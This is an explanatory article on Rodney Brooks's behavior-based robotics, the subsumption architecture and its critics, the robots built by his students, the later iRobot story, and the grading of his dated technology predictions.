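# Rodney Brooks's influence: his students, behavior-based robotics and his scored predictions

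## Rodney Brooks and behavior-based robotics

Rodney Brooks, born in Adelaide in 1954, is a roboticist who spent most of his academic career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studied pure mathematics at Flinders University in South Australia, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. His official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, records that he directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and then its larger successor, CSAIL, from 1997 to 2007. It also lists his companies: iRobot, which he helped found in 1990, Rethink Robotics, which ran from 2008 to 2018, and Robust AI, where he is chief technology officer. He is known mainly for behavior-based robotics, in which many simple behaviors that link sensing to action run at the same time and control a robot with little or no central planning. Since 2018 he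 has also published technology forecasts with specific dates and graded himself on them every January.

### The robots Brooks rejected

When Brooks reached MIT, most researchers working on intelligent mobile robots had the robot sense its surroundings, build a model of them, plan a route through the model and then follow it. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks called this the sense-model-plan-act framework and traced it to three early robots. The best known was Shakey, which the research institute SRI ran in California in the late 1960s. The others were the Stanford Cart and Hilare, a robot in Toulouse, France.

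All three relied on the most powerful off-board computers their builders could get, and they worked in rooms that the builders had simplified. They were still very slow. Hans Moravec's Cart needed ten to fifteen minutes to advance one metre. Brooks attributed most of the delay to perception and model building, because planning and acting took little of the computing time, so a better planner would have helped very little.

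A robot's model of the world is accurate only for the moment of sensing, so slowness made the model more likely to be out of date by the time the robot acted. Shakey's experimenters sometimes played "gremlin" by secretly moving a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot registered the change only if the block mattered to its current task. The Cart lost track of its own position as the shadows moved with the sun. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Erann Gat (1998) describes a related hazard from his time building robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. When one step of a plan turns out unexpectedly, the robot carries on with the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances, and a researcher has to run after it to hit the emergency stop.

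### Allen and its three layers

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided the problem of robot control by behavior instead of by processing stage. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, numbered from 0. The lowest three are avoiding contact with objects, wandering about without hitting things, and exploring by heading for distant places that look reachable. Map building comes next, and reasoning about objects and plans is near the top. An engineer first builds a complete control system for level 0, from sensors to motors, debugs it and then leaves it unchanged. The engineer then adds a layer for level 1 on top, and so on. Higher layers can override the inputs or outputs of lower layers, which keep running. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

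Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. No module that Brooks had written needed more than sixteen states. The modules share no memory and have no central controller. They send short messages along fixed wires, and a message is lost if the receiving module doesn't read it in time.

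A single extra wire can override a module. If the wire ends at the module's output, a signal on it *inhibits* that output, blocking anything the module sends during a set period. If the wire ends at an input, a signal on it *suppresses* the usual incoming messages for a set period and replaces them.

The robot, which the group named Allen, stood about 30 inches high and carried two cameras and a ring of twelve sonar range finders. In its bottom layer, avoid, a Sonar module turned the readings into a rough map of obstacles centred on the robot. A Collide module sent a halt signal whenever the map showed an obstacle directly ahead. A Feelforce module treated each detected point as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that fell off as the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the total was large enough, a Runaway module commanded the robot to turn in the direction of the combined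 force and roll that way.

If one obstacle is 1 m ahead of Allen and another is 2 m to its left, the first pushes the robot straight back with a force of 1/1² = 1, in arbitrary units, and the second pushes it to the right with a force of 1/2² = 0.25. The combined force is √(1² + 0.25²), or about 1.03, and points backward, about 14 degrees toward the robot's right. Allen moves in that direction by turning most of the way round and driving off. If the left-hand obstacle were only half a metre away, its push would rise to 4 and the robot would move mostly sideways. No module identifies the obstacles or plans a route.

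The second layer, wander, adds a Wander module that produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and an Avoid module that treats this heading as one more force. Suppose the same two obstacles are present and Wander supplies a push of strength 2 straight ahead. Avoid adds this push to the total that Feelforce computed in the layer below and gets 1 ahead and 0.25 to the right, so it commands the robot to go forward and slightly right. Meanwhile, Runaway is still sending its command to retreat. Both commands go to the Turn module, which drives the motors, but Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at Turn's input and replaces it. If Avoid stops sending commands, the suppression lapses and Runaway's commands get through again. Collide can halt the robot at any time.

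In the third layer, explore, a module called Whenlook detects when Allen has stood idle for a few seconds. It then inhibits wandering so that the robot stays put while other modules look for a corridor of free space. A Pathplan module sends headings toward the end of that corridor to Avoid, where they suppress the random headings from Wander. Avoid adjusts them to steer the robot around obstacles, as before.

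Allen wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a door or between rows of disk drives. Occasionally a bad sonar reading placed the goal on the far side of a wall. Allen would then stop where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled, and after a few idle seconds Whenlook would start a new search. This let Allen recover reasonably well from an impossible goal without a model of the wall.

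The demonstration covered much less than the scheme. The vision module for the third layer did not exist yet, so Brooks used a sonar routine instead, and he had built nothing from level 3 upward. Most of Allen's computing also happened off the robot, as Shakey's had.

Brooks extended the method from wheeled robots to legged ones with Genghis, a six-legged robot he described in 1989. Its controller was a network of 57 finite state machines, none of which contained a plan of the walk. Brooks again added abilities in order, starting with standing up and simple walking, then coping with rough ground, and finally following a warm moving body such as a person.

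### From the office door to the main journal

In *Peer Review*, an essay on his blog, Brooks recalls that both reviewers of the 1986 paper recommended against publishing it, though one was quite encouraging, and that the editor, George Bekey, published it anyway. The paper had just under 12,000 citations when Brooks wrote the essay.

A companion paper on the philosophy behind the robots was harder to publish. One reviewer called it "an extended, wandering complaint" with no scientific content. Brooks posted this and other rejections on his office door. He expanded the paper, cut a passage about robot vacuum cleaners, titled it "Intelligence Without Representation" and kept submitting it until the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 1991. That year he also won the Computers and Thought Award, which came with an invitation to publish a paper of any length without review. He used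 it to publish the 27-page "Intelligence Without Reason". Brooks describes the rejections without self-pity. He writes that most revolutionary ideas are wrong and that reviewers are hostile to all of them.

"Intelligence Without Representation" argues partly from evolution. Insects appeared some 450 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing within the last 5,000 years. Brooks reasoned that if most of evolutionary time went into developing movement and sensing in a changing world, then that was probably the hard part, and language and expert reasoning may be fairly simple once it is in place. The paper also criticizes how researchers used abstraction. A programmer who tells a computer that a person can sit on a chair has already picked out the chair from the clutter of a real room and decided which of its properties matter. The program then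 only has to search through tidy symbols. Brooks thought that researchers were doing the intelligent part themselves and crediting the machine with the rest. He proposed that a robot use the world as its own model and sense it again whenever it needed to know something. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) made the same case, using the example of an animal that nobody would consider stupid for being unable to play chess.

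"Intelligence Without Reason" is more of a history. Brooks argues that the design of computers, with one fast processor and a large passive memory, had shaped the field's theories of thought. He points out that Alan Turing chose games and codebreaking as early problems for machines because they needed little contact with the outside world. He contrasts this tradition with four features of the new robots: they deal with the here and now (situatedness), they have bodies, part of their intelligence comes from their physical coupling to the world, and their competence emerges from interactions that are hard to attribute to any one component. He also credits others who had reached similar conclusions around the same time, including Philip Agre and David Chapman, and Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling.

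The robots Allen and Genghis supported much of the argument by moving competently in real time without the complete internal model of their surroundings that much of the field had assumed they would need. They provided no comparable evidence about language or reasoning, and the claim that these would come easily later was speculative. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks conceded that nothing built so far came close to many people's dreams for such machines.

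How far Brooks meant to do without representation is less clear than his title suggests. A later historical study that reuses the title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics thought he allowed no representation at all. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks was already reporting work that used representations, plans, goals and learning, though not in the traditional way. Probably the best reading comes from the philosopher Vincent Müller (2007), who argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as anyone else's, and that what Brooks really rejected was central control.

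Brooks's insistence on physical bodies also drew criticism. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to both 1991 papers, agrees that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denies that the agents must be robots. It argues that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and that experiments in them cost far less.

### Earwigs and people

The main objection came from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, which *Artificial Intelligence* printed directly after Brooks's own paper. Kirsh attributes to Brooks the view that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept takes more than having an internal signal. A creature with the concept *red* can recognise that apples and paint may both be red, and can consider whether an object it has never seen is red. Kirsh observes that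 Brooks's robots would be full of representations if a signal that only varies with something in the world counted as one.

Kirsh concedes that perception can replace thought when the scene in front of a creature gives it enough guidance. A player can complete a jigsaw puzzle by eye, for example, although the task seems to require thought, because the shape of the gap determines which piece fits and a correct placement never spoils a later one.

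Kirsh disputes how much of life is like that. He names five kinds of activity that are not: dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict; preparing for things beyond the range of the senses; following advice or a recipe written from someone else's point of view; solving problems, such as how to make room for a pot in a full refrigerator; and creative activity, which includes much of language. Making tea for guests combines both sorts of activity. Pouring and stirring might run on reflexes of Brooks's sort, but the number of cups depends on people in another room. Kirsh also answers the complaint that thought is too slow for action. He points out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and argues that concepts must somehow be involved.

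Brooks replied to Kirsh in "From earwigs to humans" (1997). He accepted much of Kirsh's description, agreeing that behavior-based robots had so far imitated the locomotion and navigation of insects, had done very little serious manipulation of objects, and were insect-like even in their social behavior. He did not accept that further progress required a return to traditional AI. His group had begun work on Cog, a robot with a humanlike upper body, and he expected that scaling up through such a machine would produce a very different picture of human intelligence. This research plan gave a reason to think that robots might achieve the five kinds of activity without returning to traditional AI, but no robot had yet done so.

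### Planning returns

Robot builders had meanwhile run into practical limits. In Gat's account, subsumption was a dramatic success at first, and Brooks's robots moved quickly around the laboratory while their rivals were still computing plans. The approach peaked with Herbert, a robot from Brooks's group that looked for soda cans in offices and brought them back. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing the whole task flawlessly, and no later robot built purely on subsumption had matched it.

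He suspected that the wiring was the problem. In a passage that Gat quotes, an engineer named Hartley reported in 1991 that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody can design the layers independently, and a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of the entire controller. Hartley also found cases in which the lower layer should take priority. Allen's layers are interdependent in this way. Avoid relies on the force that Feelforce computes one layer down, so anyone who rewrites Feelforce has to consider Avoid.

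Working without memory also had drawbacks. Sonar pulses can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so the wall disappears from the readings. A robot that had stored the wall's position a moment earlier would do better than one that relied only on its current readings.

Around 1990 at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at nearly the same design. Gat, who led one of them, explains the design by what each of its three parts needs to remember. The *controller* runs tight loops from sensors to motors, which produce behaviors such as following a wall, and stores almost nothing. The *sequencer* remembers what has happened so far and uses it to decide which behaviors should run now. The *deliberator* does slow computation, including planning, and the robot may switch behaviors several times before the deliberator finishes. The controller's routines also have to detect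 their own failures so that the upper parts can respond. In 1998 Gat called this three-layer architecture the de facto standard.

Brooks had dismissed combining reactive control with a planner in 1991, saying that it merely pushed the limits of the reasoning system a little further into the future. Gat has a stake in the dispute, but his evidence on the engineering is stronger than Brooks's. Most builders kept Brooks's fast reactive loops and added a planner back on top.

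Ronald Arkin developed one of the hybrids that Brooks criticised. Gat lists Arkin's architecture among those developed more or less independently of subsumption. From 1987 Arkin built robot navigation out of *motor schemas*, simple behaviors that each output an arrow representing a direction and speed. The robot adds the arrows and follows the result. Feelforce does something similar inside a single layer of Allen, but between layers Brooks had one command replace another instead of blending them. Arkin also had a planner choose which schemas to run. Behavior-based robotics therefore had more than one founder, and the hybrid form that prevailed is at least as close to Arkin's work as to Brooks's.

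### Behavior trees and trained robots

In his blog essay, Brooks claims that subsumption led directly to iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also claims that the behavior tree, a descendant of subsumption, is now the basis of most video games.

A behavior tree is a tree-shaped program that checks conditions and selects which behavior a robot or game character runs. A signal passes down from the root many times a second, and each behavior it reaches returns success, failure or "running". A *fallback* node tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first that does not fail. A *sequence* node tries its branches in the same order but stops at the first that does not succeed.

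Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed in 2017 that behavior trees generalize the subsumption architecture. In the equivalent tree, the behaviors sit under one fallback node in order of priority, with the highest on the left. Each returns "running" when it needs control and "failure" when it doesn't, so the leftmost behavior that needs control gets it, which has the same effect as suppressing those to its right. For example, a robot might stop if it overheats, otherwise recharge if its battery is low, and otherwise work. Trees can also express sequences of steps, which a priority ordering alone cannot. Because every branch returns success, failure or running, an engineer can replace one without modifying the others, which largely answers Hartley's complaint.

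The construction captures choice by priority but not the way a higher layer can use a lower layer's intermediate results, as Avoid does with Feelforce. A mathematical generalization also doesn't show that one design descended from the other. Game developers reached behavior trees through hierarchical state machines, which Damian Isla described in 2005 for the game *Halo 2*. Brooks's ideas were circulating by then, but the evidence is too weak to call behavior trees a descendant of his work.

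More recent robots depart from Brooks's approach in another way. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. "π0.5" (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes one trained on recordings from several kinds of robot, together with images and text from the web. The company then had robots use it to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model first produces a short subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, then a brief burst of movement to carry it out, and then takes in new camera images.

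Like Brooks's robots, this one has a body, works in ordinary rooms that nobody has tidied into simple shapes, and acts from fresh sensing without a programmer's map of the kitchen. But its behaviour comes from training instead of from layers that engineers built. An engineer could disconnect Allen's explore layer and still have a robot that wandered safely, or read through the Avoid module to see why the robot turned right. One large network has no separate parts like these, so nobody can debug its obstacle avoidance, freeze it and build the rest on top.

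The subtask expressed in words is close to what Gat assigned to a sequencer, and a robot that acts on a spoken request is taking advice, the third item on Kirsh's list. When Physical Intelligence removed the web data from training, the model did worse with unfamiliar kinds of object. Some of what the robot used in those kitchens came from pictures and sentences that people had put online, without any robot having to learn it through physical experience.

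## Experiments and machines by his students and lab members

Brooks supervised several people who went on to build robot teams and social robots, but the public lists of his students differ. Academic Tree's *Rodney Allen Brooks* lists eight graduate students, including Maja Matarić and Lynne Parker, but omits two of the best known, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati. The title pages of all four students' dissertations name Brooks as supervisor, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Brian Michael Scassellati* lists him as Scassellati's adviser.

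Many other people worked in the lab without being his doctoral students. Around 2000, the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab's *People Working on Cog* listed four graduate students on the team building Cog, the lab's humanoid robot: Scassellati, Bryan Adams, Aaron Edsinger and Matthew Marjanovic. Brooks described himself there as thesis adviser to all the graduate students. The team also included Una-May O'Reilly, a research scientist, and Chris Scarpino, a research engineer. Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, who founded iRobot with Brooks, also studied at MIT but did not take doctorates under him.

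Four more people on Academic Tree's list had quite different careers. Holly Yanco became a professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, where she works on how people operate robots and how to test robots. Yoky Matsuoka studied robotic hands and the nervous system, then moved into consumer technology at Google and Nest. Charles Isbell turned to machine learning and university administration, and became chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2025. Charlie Kemp worked on robots that help people with disabilities and founded Hello Robot with Edsinger.

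The dissertations describe how the students' robots worked, so they are better evidence of what the students took from Brooks than a list of names, which shows little more than whom he supervised.

### Toto and the Nerd Herd

Matarić's first robot, Toto, had a map, which is surprising for a machine from Brooks's lab. She built it for her master's degree and described it in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990). Toto's bottom layer had a few reflex-like rules that together made it follow walls and the edges of furniture. The next layer recognised landmarks from the robot's own motion. For example, if the robot kept a steady heading for a long stretch with something always on its right, that was probably a wall. The top layer stored each landmark as a separate behavior, linked to the behaviors for neighbouring landmarks.

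When Toto detected a landmark, all of these behaviors compared it with their own descriptions at once, so finding the robot's position took no longer on a large map than on a small one. Toto planned a trip by sending a signal from the destination's behavior to its neighbors, which passed the signal on until it reached the behavior for the robot's current landmark. Toto then followed the shortest path back along the links. If the path was blocked, it changed the map and looked for another route.

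*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials of the robot Toto over two months in a cluttered office, where a marker on its base drew its path on the floor tiles. Toto could travel to a chosen place that it could not sense from where it was, which Brooks's robot Allen could not do. Kirsh had argued that preparing for things beyond the range of the senses requires concepts. An office map is a very modest case, but it shows that a robot could plan a route without a central planner or a single stored model.

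For her doctorate, Matarić moved on to a group of 20 robots called the Nerd Herd, which she described in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994). Each robot was about a foot long and had infrared and contact sensors, and a radio for broadcasting its position to others nearby. She gave each robot five basic behaviors: wandering without collisions, following another robot, gathering, spreading out, and going to a "home" location.

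Matarić combined these behaviors in two ways. For flocking, each robot added the outputs of safe wandering, gathering and homing. For foraging, it switched between behaviors, wandering until it found a puck and then carrying it home. Adding outputs resembles Arkin's motor schemas more than Brooks's subsumption architecture.

She ran at least 50 trials of each basic behavior, using the physical robots and a simulator that could hold up to 50. She also compared her method with a central controller that knew every robot's position. At spreading out and gathering, the independent robots were slower only by a constant factor, so the central controller's relative advantage didn't increase as the group grew. Foraging was slow, and in one run seven robots had brought home about eight pucks after 13.7 minutes. Most of the runs plotted in her overview use three to seven robots, although Discover (1995)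 reported that she had got 14 to cooperate at once.

Matarić then had a smaller group learn when to use each behavior. A robot distinguished situations by four yes-or-no facts: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether its internal clock said night. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible situations. She compared three learning methods, with 20 trials of each:

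- Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice, received a reward only when a robot dropped a puck at home.
- Another method also rewarded intermediate steps, such as picking up a puck.
- The most successful method added two running measures of progress, one for getting away from another robot and one for getting closer to home.

Only the method with both progress measures consistently learned the complete set of choices. Matarić had supplied the behaviors, the four facts and the measures of progress, so the robots only had to learn which behavior to use in each situation. This was still a clear departure from Allen, whose priorities Brooks had fixed in the wiring.

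### ALLIANCE

The robots in the Nerd Herd were nearly identical. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation* (1994), Parker wanted teams of two to ten dissimilar robots to finish a job even if some broke down. Her motivating example was the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, where a remote-controlled robot failed immediately and the most useful machine was reportedly a radio-controlled toy car carrying a video camera.

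Her system, ALLIANCE, has no leader and no negotiation. Each robot keeps a number, called its motivation, for every task it can do. The number grows while the robot's sensors indicate that the task still needs doing. When it passes a threshold, the robot starts the task and announces this by radio. When another robot hears the announcement, its own motivation for that task grows more slowly.

Suppose a robot starts a task when its motivation reaches 100, and motivation normally grows by 5 a second but only by 1 a second when a teammate has claimed the task. The robot will start an unclaimed task after 20 seconds, but will wait 100 seconds if a teammate has just claimed it. If the teammate finishes within that time, the task is no longer needed and the waiting robot's motivation falls to zero. If the teammate is stuck, the waiting robot takes over and the stuck one gives up. Parker called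 the growth *impatience* and the giving up *acquiescence*. The scheme works even when a robot has a fault it can't detect, because its claim to a task delays its teammates for only a limited time.

Parker logged more than 50 runs of a mock hazardous waste cleanup. The robots had to find a "spill" of small cylinders, move it across the room and report progress regularly from the entrance. In one experiment she obstructed the robot searching for the spills. A teammate took over and used a different search method because its own side sensors had failed in earlier runs. In another she removed one of three robots partway through. The robot that had been reporting began moving a spill, and both remaining robots then paused their work from time to time to report.

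The experiment used harmless waste, and the robots reported progress by playing a tune on a buzzer. A more serious limitation is that ALLIANCE assumes tasks are largely independent. Parker gives the example of clumsy cleaning robots that spill rubbish on the floor while emptying the bins. Unless the designer specifies that the bins come first, the robots may clean the floor twice.

Of the four dissertations, Parker's stays closest to subsumption. Low-level behaviors such as obstacle avoidance usually keep running while higher ones start and stop. But a robot cannot search for a spill and carry one at the same time, so she added the motivations to switch whole sets of behaviors on and off.

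### Cog and Kismet

In 1993 Brooks's lab began building Cog, the humanlike upper body with which he hoped to answer Kirsh. *Humanoid Robots* (Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2000) describes a machine with 22 movable joints: six in each arm, seven in the head and three in the torso.

To reach for things, Cog first learned a map of which eye movements would bring an object to the centre of its view. It then reached, looked at where its hand had ended up, and used this map to work out how far it had missed. After a few hours of practice without a teacher, it could reach effectively, although its builders had given it no fixed model of its arm. With a separate controller based on simulated spinal neurons, Cog could turn a crank, saw wood and play with a Slinky. These were good results in motor control, but far from the picture of human intelligence that Brooks had hoped for.

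Breazeal had joined the lab when it was building insect-like robots, and her master's project was Hannibal, a six-legged robot with sixty sensors that succeeded Genghis. According to Time's *The Machine Nurturer*, she then became chief architect of Cog. In the acknowledgements to her doctoral dissertation, *Sociable Machines* (2000), she recalls running Cog's arm and vision programs at the same time, although the two did not communicate. When she wiggled an eraser in front of the robot, its eyes followed the eraser and its arm reached for it and missed. Anyone watching would have thought that Cog was playing a game with her. Breazeal concluded that social interaction would be easier to achieve than she had expected, and that it called for a less intimidating robot.

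Breazeal's Kismet was a robotic head that ran on fifteen networked computers. She modelled its behavior on how an infant interacts with a caregiver. Kismet responded to faces, movement and tone of voice, and its gaze, posture, facial expressions and babbling were meant to help it control the interaction. For example, if a person teaching a robot moves too fast, the robot can look confused, and most people will slow down without being told.

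Kismet chose where to look by scoring what its cameras saw for colour, motion and resemblance to a face, then adding the scores with weights that depended on its current needs. Suppose a bright moving toy scores 0.9 for colour and motion, and a still face scores 0.6 for resemblance to a face. With equal weights, Kismet looks at the toy. If it has had too little social contact and doubles the weight on faces, the face scores 1.2 and Kismet looks at it instead. A striking enough toy could still attract its attention, and the score of anything it had looked at for a while declined.

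Breazeal tested the parts of Kismet's system with people who had no experience with the robot, to see whether they could read its expressions, whether it responded properly to their cues, and whether they and the robot could take turns. She evaluated the person and the robot together, which suits a machine designed for company but makes it hard to tell how much the person contributed to a successful exchange. Her larger aim was a robot that learned from people as a child does. Kismet had the attention, expressions and turn-taking that such learning would need, but Breazeal left the learning to future work.

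### Theory of mind for Cog

People routinely work out what others see, want and believe, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. In *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, Scassellati (2001) tried to give Cog the beginnings of this ability. He combined two accounts of child development, by the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen and Alan Leslie, into a sequence of programs.

Cog first picked out interesting objects and tracked their paths. It then used simple physical rules to classify each object as moving by itself or not. A ball that rolls in a straight line and bounces off a wall obeys the rules for lifeless objects, while one that speeds up or turns with nothing touching it does not. Cog treated only self-moving things as capable of attention or intention. It estimated a person's attention from the direction of the head and inferred simple intentions from movement,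 such as approaching an object or backing away from it.

Scassellati compared Cog's judgments of 30 moving patterns with those of human observers. He also had Cog copy movements such as waving, but only those of things it had classed as self-moving. Cog could not attribute beliefs, as children do in a standard test of theory of mind when they realise that someone who left the room will look for a toy where it used to be. Scassellati listed that kind of ability among future extensions.

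Cog, with its explicit rules about physics and limited model of other agents, was very different from Allen, with its sixteen-state modules. But Brooks's influence is easy to see in the methods chapter, where Scassellati rejects a single complete internal model and a single central controller. He proposes development, social interaction, a physical body and the integration of many senses as the basis of intelligence. Brooks, Breazeal, Scassellati and other colleagues had set out the same list in a 1998 paper.

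In their acknowledgements, Scassellati and Breazeal both thank Brooks for letting them attempt projects that other laboratories would have thought too ambitious, and Parker thanks him for a mixture of "guidance and non-interference". People are usually generous in acknowledgements, but these fit the dissertations, whose robots and choice of problems are more alike than their methods of control.

### Trials with patients, students and families

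Matarić at the University of Southern California, Breazeal at MIT and Scassellati at Yale went on to develop socially assistive robots, which help people through conversation, coaching or company. Trials of these robots test whether people benefit from them, and whether a physical robot helps more than a screen.

Cory Kidd and Breazeal published a weight-loss study in 2008 that lasted six weeks or more. In it, 45 people recorded their food and exercise with a small talking robot, with a computer running the same program, or on paper. People with the robot kept recording for about 51 days on average, against 36 for the computer and 27 for paper. The comparison with the computer matters most because the robot and the computer gave the same advice. But the study measured persistence and did not show that the robot's users lost more weight.

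Ten years later, Scassellati and colleagues put robots in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. Each child played social games with the robot and a caregiver for half an hour a day, and the robot adjusted the difficulty to the child's progress. By the end, the children were better at joint attention, which means following or directing another person's gaze to share interest in something. They also did better with adults when the robot was absent, so they had learned more than how to play its games. The study had no comparison group, so daily play with a caregiver might have helped without a robot, and 12 children are too few to show who benefits.

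In 2024 Mina Kian, Matarić and colleagues ran much the same three-way comparison as Kidd and Breazeal, but with a large language model. They randomly assigned 38 university students to do 15 days of cognitive behavioral therapy exercises with a robot, with a chatbot using the same model, or on worksheets. Psychological distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. The robot group also had more individual sessions with a significant drop in anxiety than the other two groups combined.

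This is weak evidence that the robot's body made the difference, because each group had only about a dozen students. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the groups differed. Over the whole period, paper worksheets did about as well as the robot at reducing distress.

In a larger study from Breazeal's group, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, Huili Chen and colleagues tested a robot that prompted conversation while parents and young children read together at home. They followed 71 parent-child pairs for one to two months and found that the robot improved the quality of the conversation. This is better evidence that a robot can remain useful after the novelty has worn off, though richer conversation does not by itself show that a child's language has improved.

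Together, the trials provide fair evidence that people keep using a physical robot and respond to it, and weaker evidence that it improves their health or development. They do not test Brooks's theory of control, because the robots rely on scripted activities, models of the user and, more recently, language models trained on text. The robots keep one idea from his lab, the conviction Breazeal took from Cog and Kismet that a machine's physical presence with a person matters.

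### From Mars to the living room

As a student, Angle built Genghis with Brooks, and then worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1989, Brooks and Anita Flynn, another member of the lab, argued for exploring planets with many small, cheap robots instead of a few large ones. The lab's later walking robot Attila was meant for such missions. Its builders wanted it to recharge from sunlight, shut down overnight and choose interesting views to send home, but when they described it, they had so far written only the behaviors for walking and basic survival.

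Brooks traces Sojourner, the rover of about 11 kilograms that NASA landed on Mars in July 1997, back to this work. Angle's company biography credits him more narrowly with helping to design behavior-controlled rovers at JPL that led to Sojourner. This is plausible because JPL built a series of small test rovers named Rocky before the mission, and Gat was among the engineers there who worked on reactive control. JPL also funded part of Parker's research at MIT.

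According to JPL's accounts of the mission, operators in California studied stereo images from the lander each day and chose points for Sojourner to drive to. On the way, the rover used lasers and cameras to detect rocks and steer around them. These fast onboard reactions resemble those of Brooks's robots, but people did the planning. JPL engineers designed and built the rover, so Brooks's lab can claim a contribution to the work that led to it, but not the rover itself.

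iRobot began under the name IS Robotics. One of its early products was research robots, and it supplied the ones in Parker's experiments. She complained mildly about the delays but reckoned that the company had saved her months or even years of building her own. MIT CSAIL records that Brooks was its chief technology officer until 2008 and sat on its board until 2011.

In 2011, iRobot's PackBots entered the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima in Japan. Their work was close to the job Parker had imagined for robot teams, but operators drove the PackBots by remote control.

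The company's best-known product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, came out in 2002. The first model had no map of the house. It spiralled outward, followed walls and changed direction when it bumped into something, and covered most of a floor by doing this for long enough. The Roomba is the clearest commercial success of Brooks's approach, which suited the job because a cheap processor could run such behaviors and a missed patch of carpet did little harm. Brooks counts 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In 2015, iRobot introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map and clean in orderly rows, and it later added mapping to much of the range.

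iRobot did not keep its lead. Amazon agreed to buy it in 2022 but abandoned the purchase in January 2024 when European regulators objected, and Angle stepped down as chief executive. Cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, continued to take its customers. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection, with a plan to transfer ownership to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots and had become its main lender.

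## The dated predictions and their results

By 2018 Brooks had helped found two robot companies. On 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) wrote that people tend to underestimate how long it takes to turn a working demonstration into a product that people buy. He then gave dates for events in three areas: cars (self-driving, electric and flying), robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review the list every 1 January until 2050, shortly after his 95th birthday. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that he had wanted to bring some realism to subjects surrounded by immense hype, and that people had accused him of pessimism.

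### How the grading works

Brooks gives each event one or more of three labels. NET 2027 means no earlier than 2027, BY 2026 means by the end of 2026, and NIML (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. A NET date is wrong only if the event happens earlier, which means Brooks was too pessimistic, and a BY date is wrong only if the event happens later or never, which means he was too optimistic. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which set a window, and some have separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product. Brooks grades each date separately.

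Brooks leaves the 2018 wording and dates unchanged. Each January he adds comments beside them and colours any date he can now judge. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), green means accurate, red means too pessimistic and deep blue means too optimistic. Light blue marks a NET date that was accurate but looks too optimistic years later, because the event still hasn't happened. For example, Brooks predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He was right, but in January 2022 he changed the grade to too optimistic, because he had expected such lanes to be the safe way to introduce the cars and nobody was building one.

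At least one date has changed between scorecards. In 2021 Brooks listed the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops as no earlier than 2022, but from 2023 he listed it as no earlier than 2021. He graded the prediction in January 2022, which fits the 2022 date, so he probably miscopied the date afterward. By his account no such service existed before either year, so the change did not affect the grade.

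Brooks (2025) added another grade, *hemming and hawing*, for an event that seems to have happened well before the date he predicted, but with a product that isn't what companies promised, mostly because it relies on hidden help from people. He can use the grade to avoid a red mark, which makes it the most debatable part of his method.

### The record after July 2026

Few of the 2018 dates are still to come. In July, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, dropped the long tables from his future scorecards and graded seven dates early. Six were NET dates of 2027 or 2028 for events that he thought could no longer happen too soon:

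- electric cars reaching 30% of US sales
- a major city closing a district to human drivers
- driverless taxis in 50 large US cities
- regular paid trips to orbit
- a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks
- a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house

The seventh was a 2026 deadline for frequent tourist flights to the edge of space. No prediction dated before 2030 is still open. Of the 19 predictions that remain, five are marked NIML ("not in my lifetime").

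The tables in that post contain 53 dates, so Brooks has graded 34. In January 2023 he counted 14 green grades and one red, and the Los Angeles Times reported the figure of 14 that year. His 2025 and 2026 scorecards give no totals. Sorting the 34 by his written comments produces this approximate breakdown:

| Label | Graded | Accurate | Too pessimistic | Too optimistic | Hemming and hawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
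| NET | 24 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BY, or a plain year | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| NIML | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 28 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

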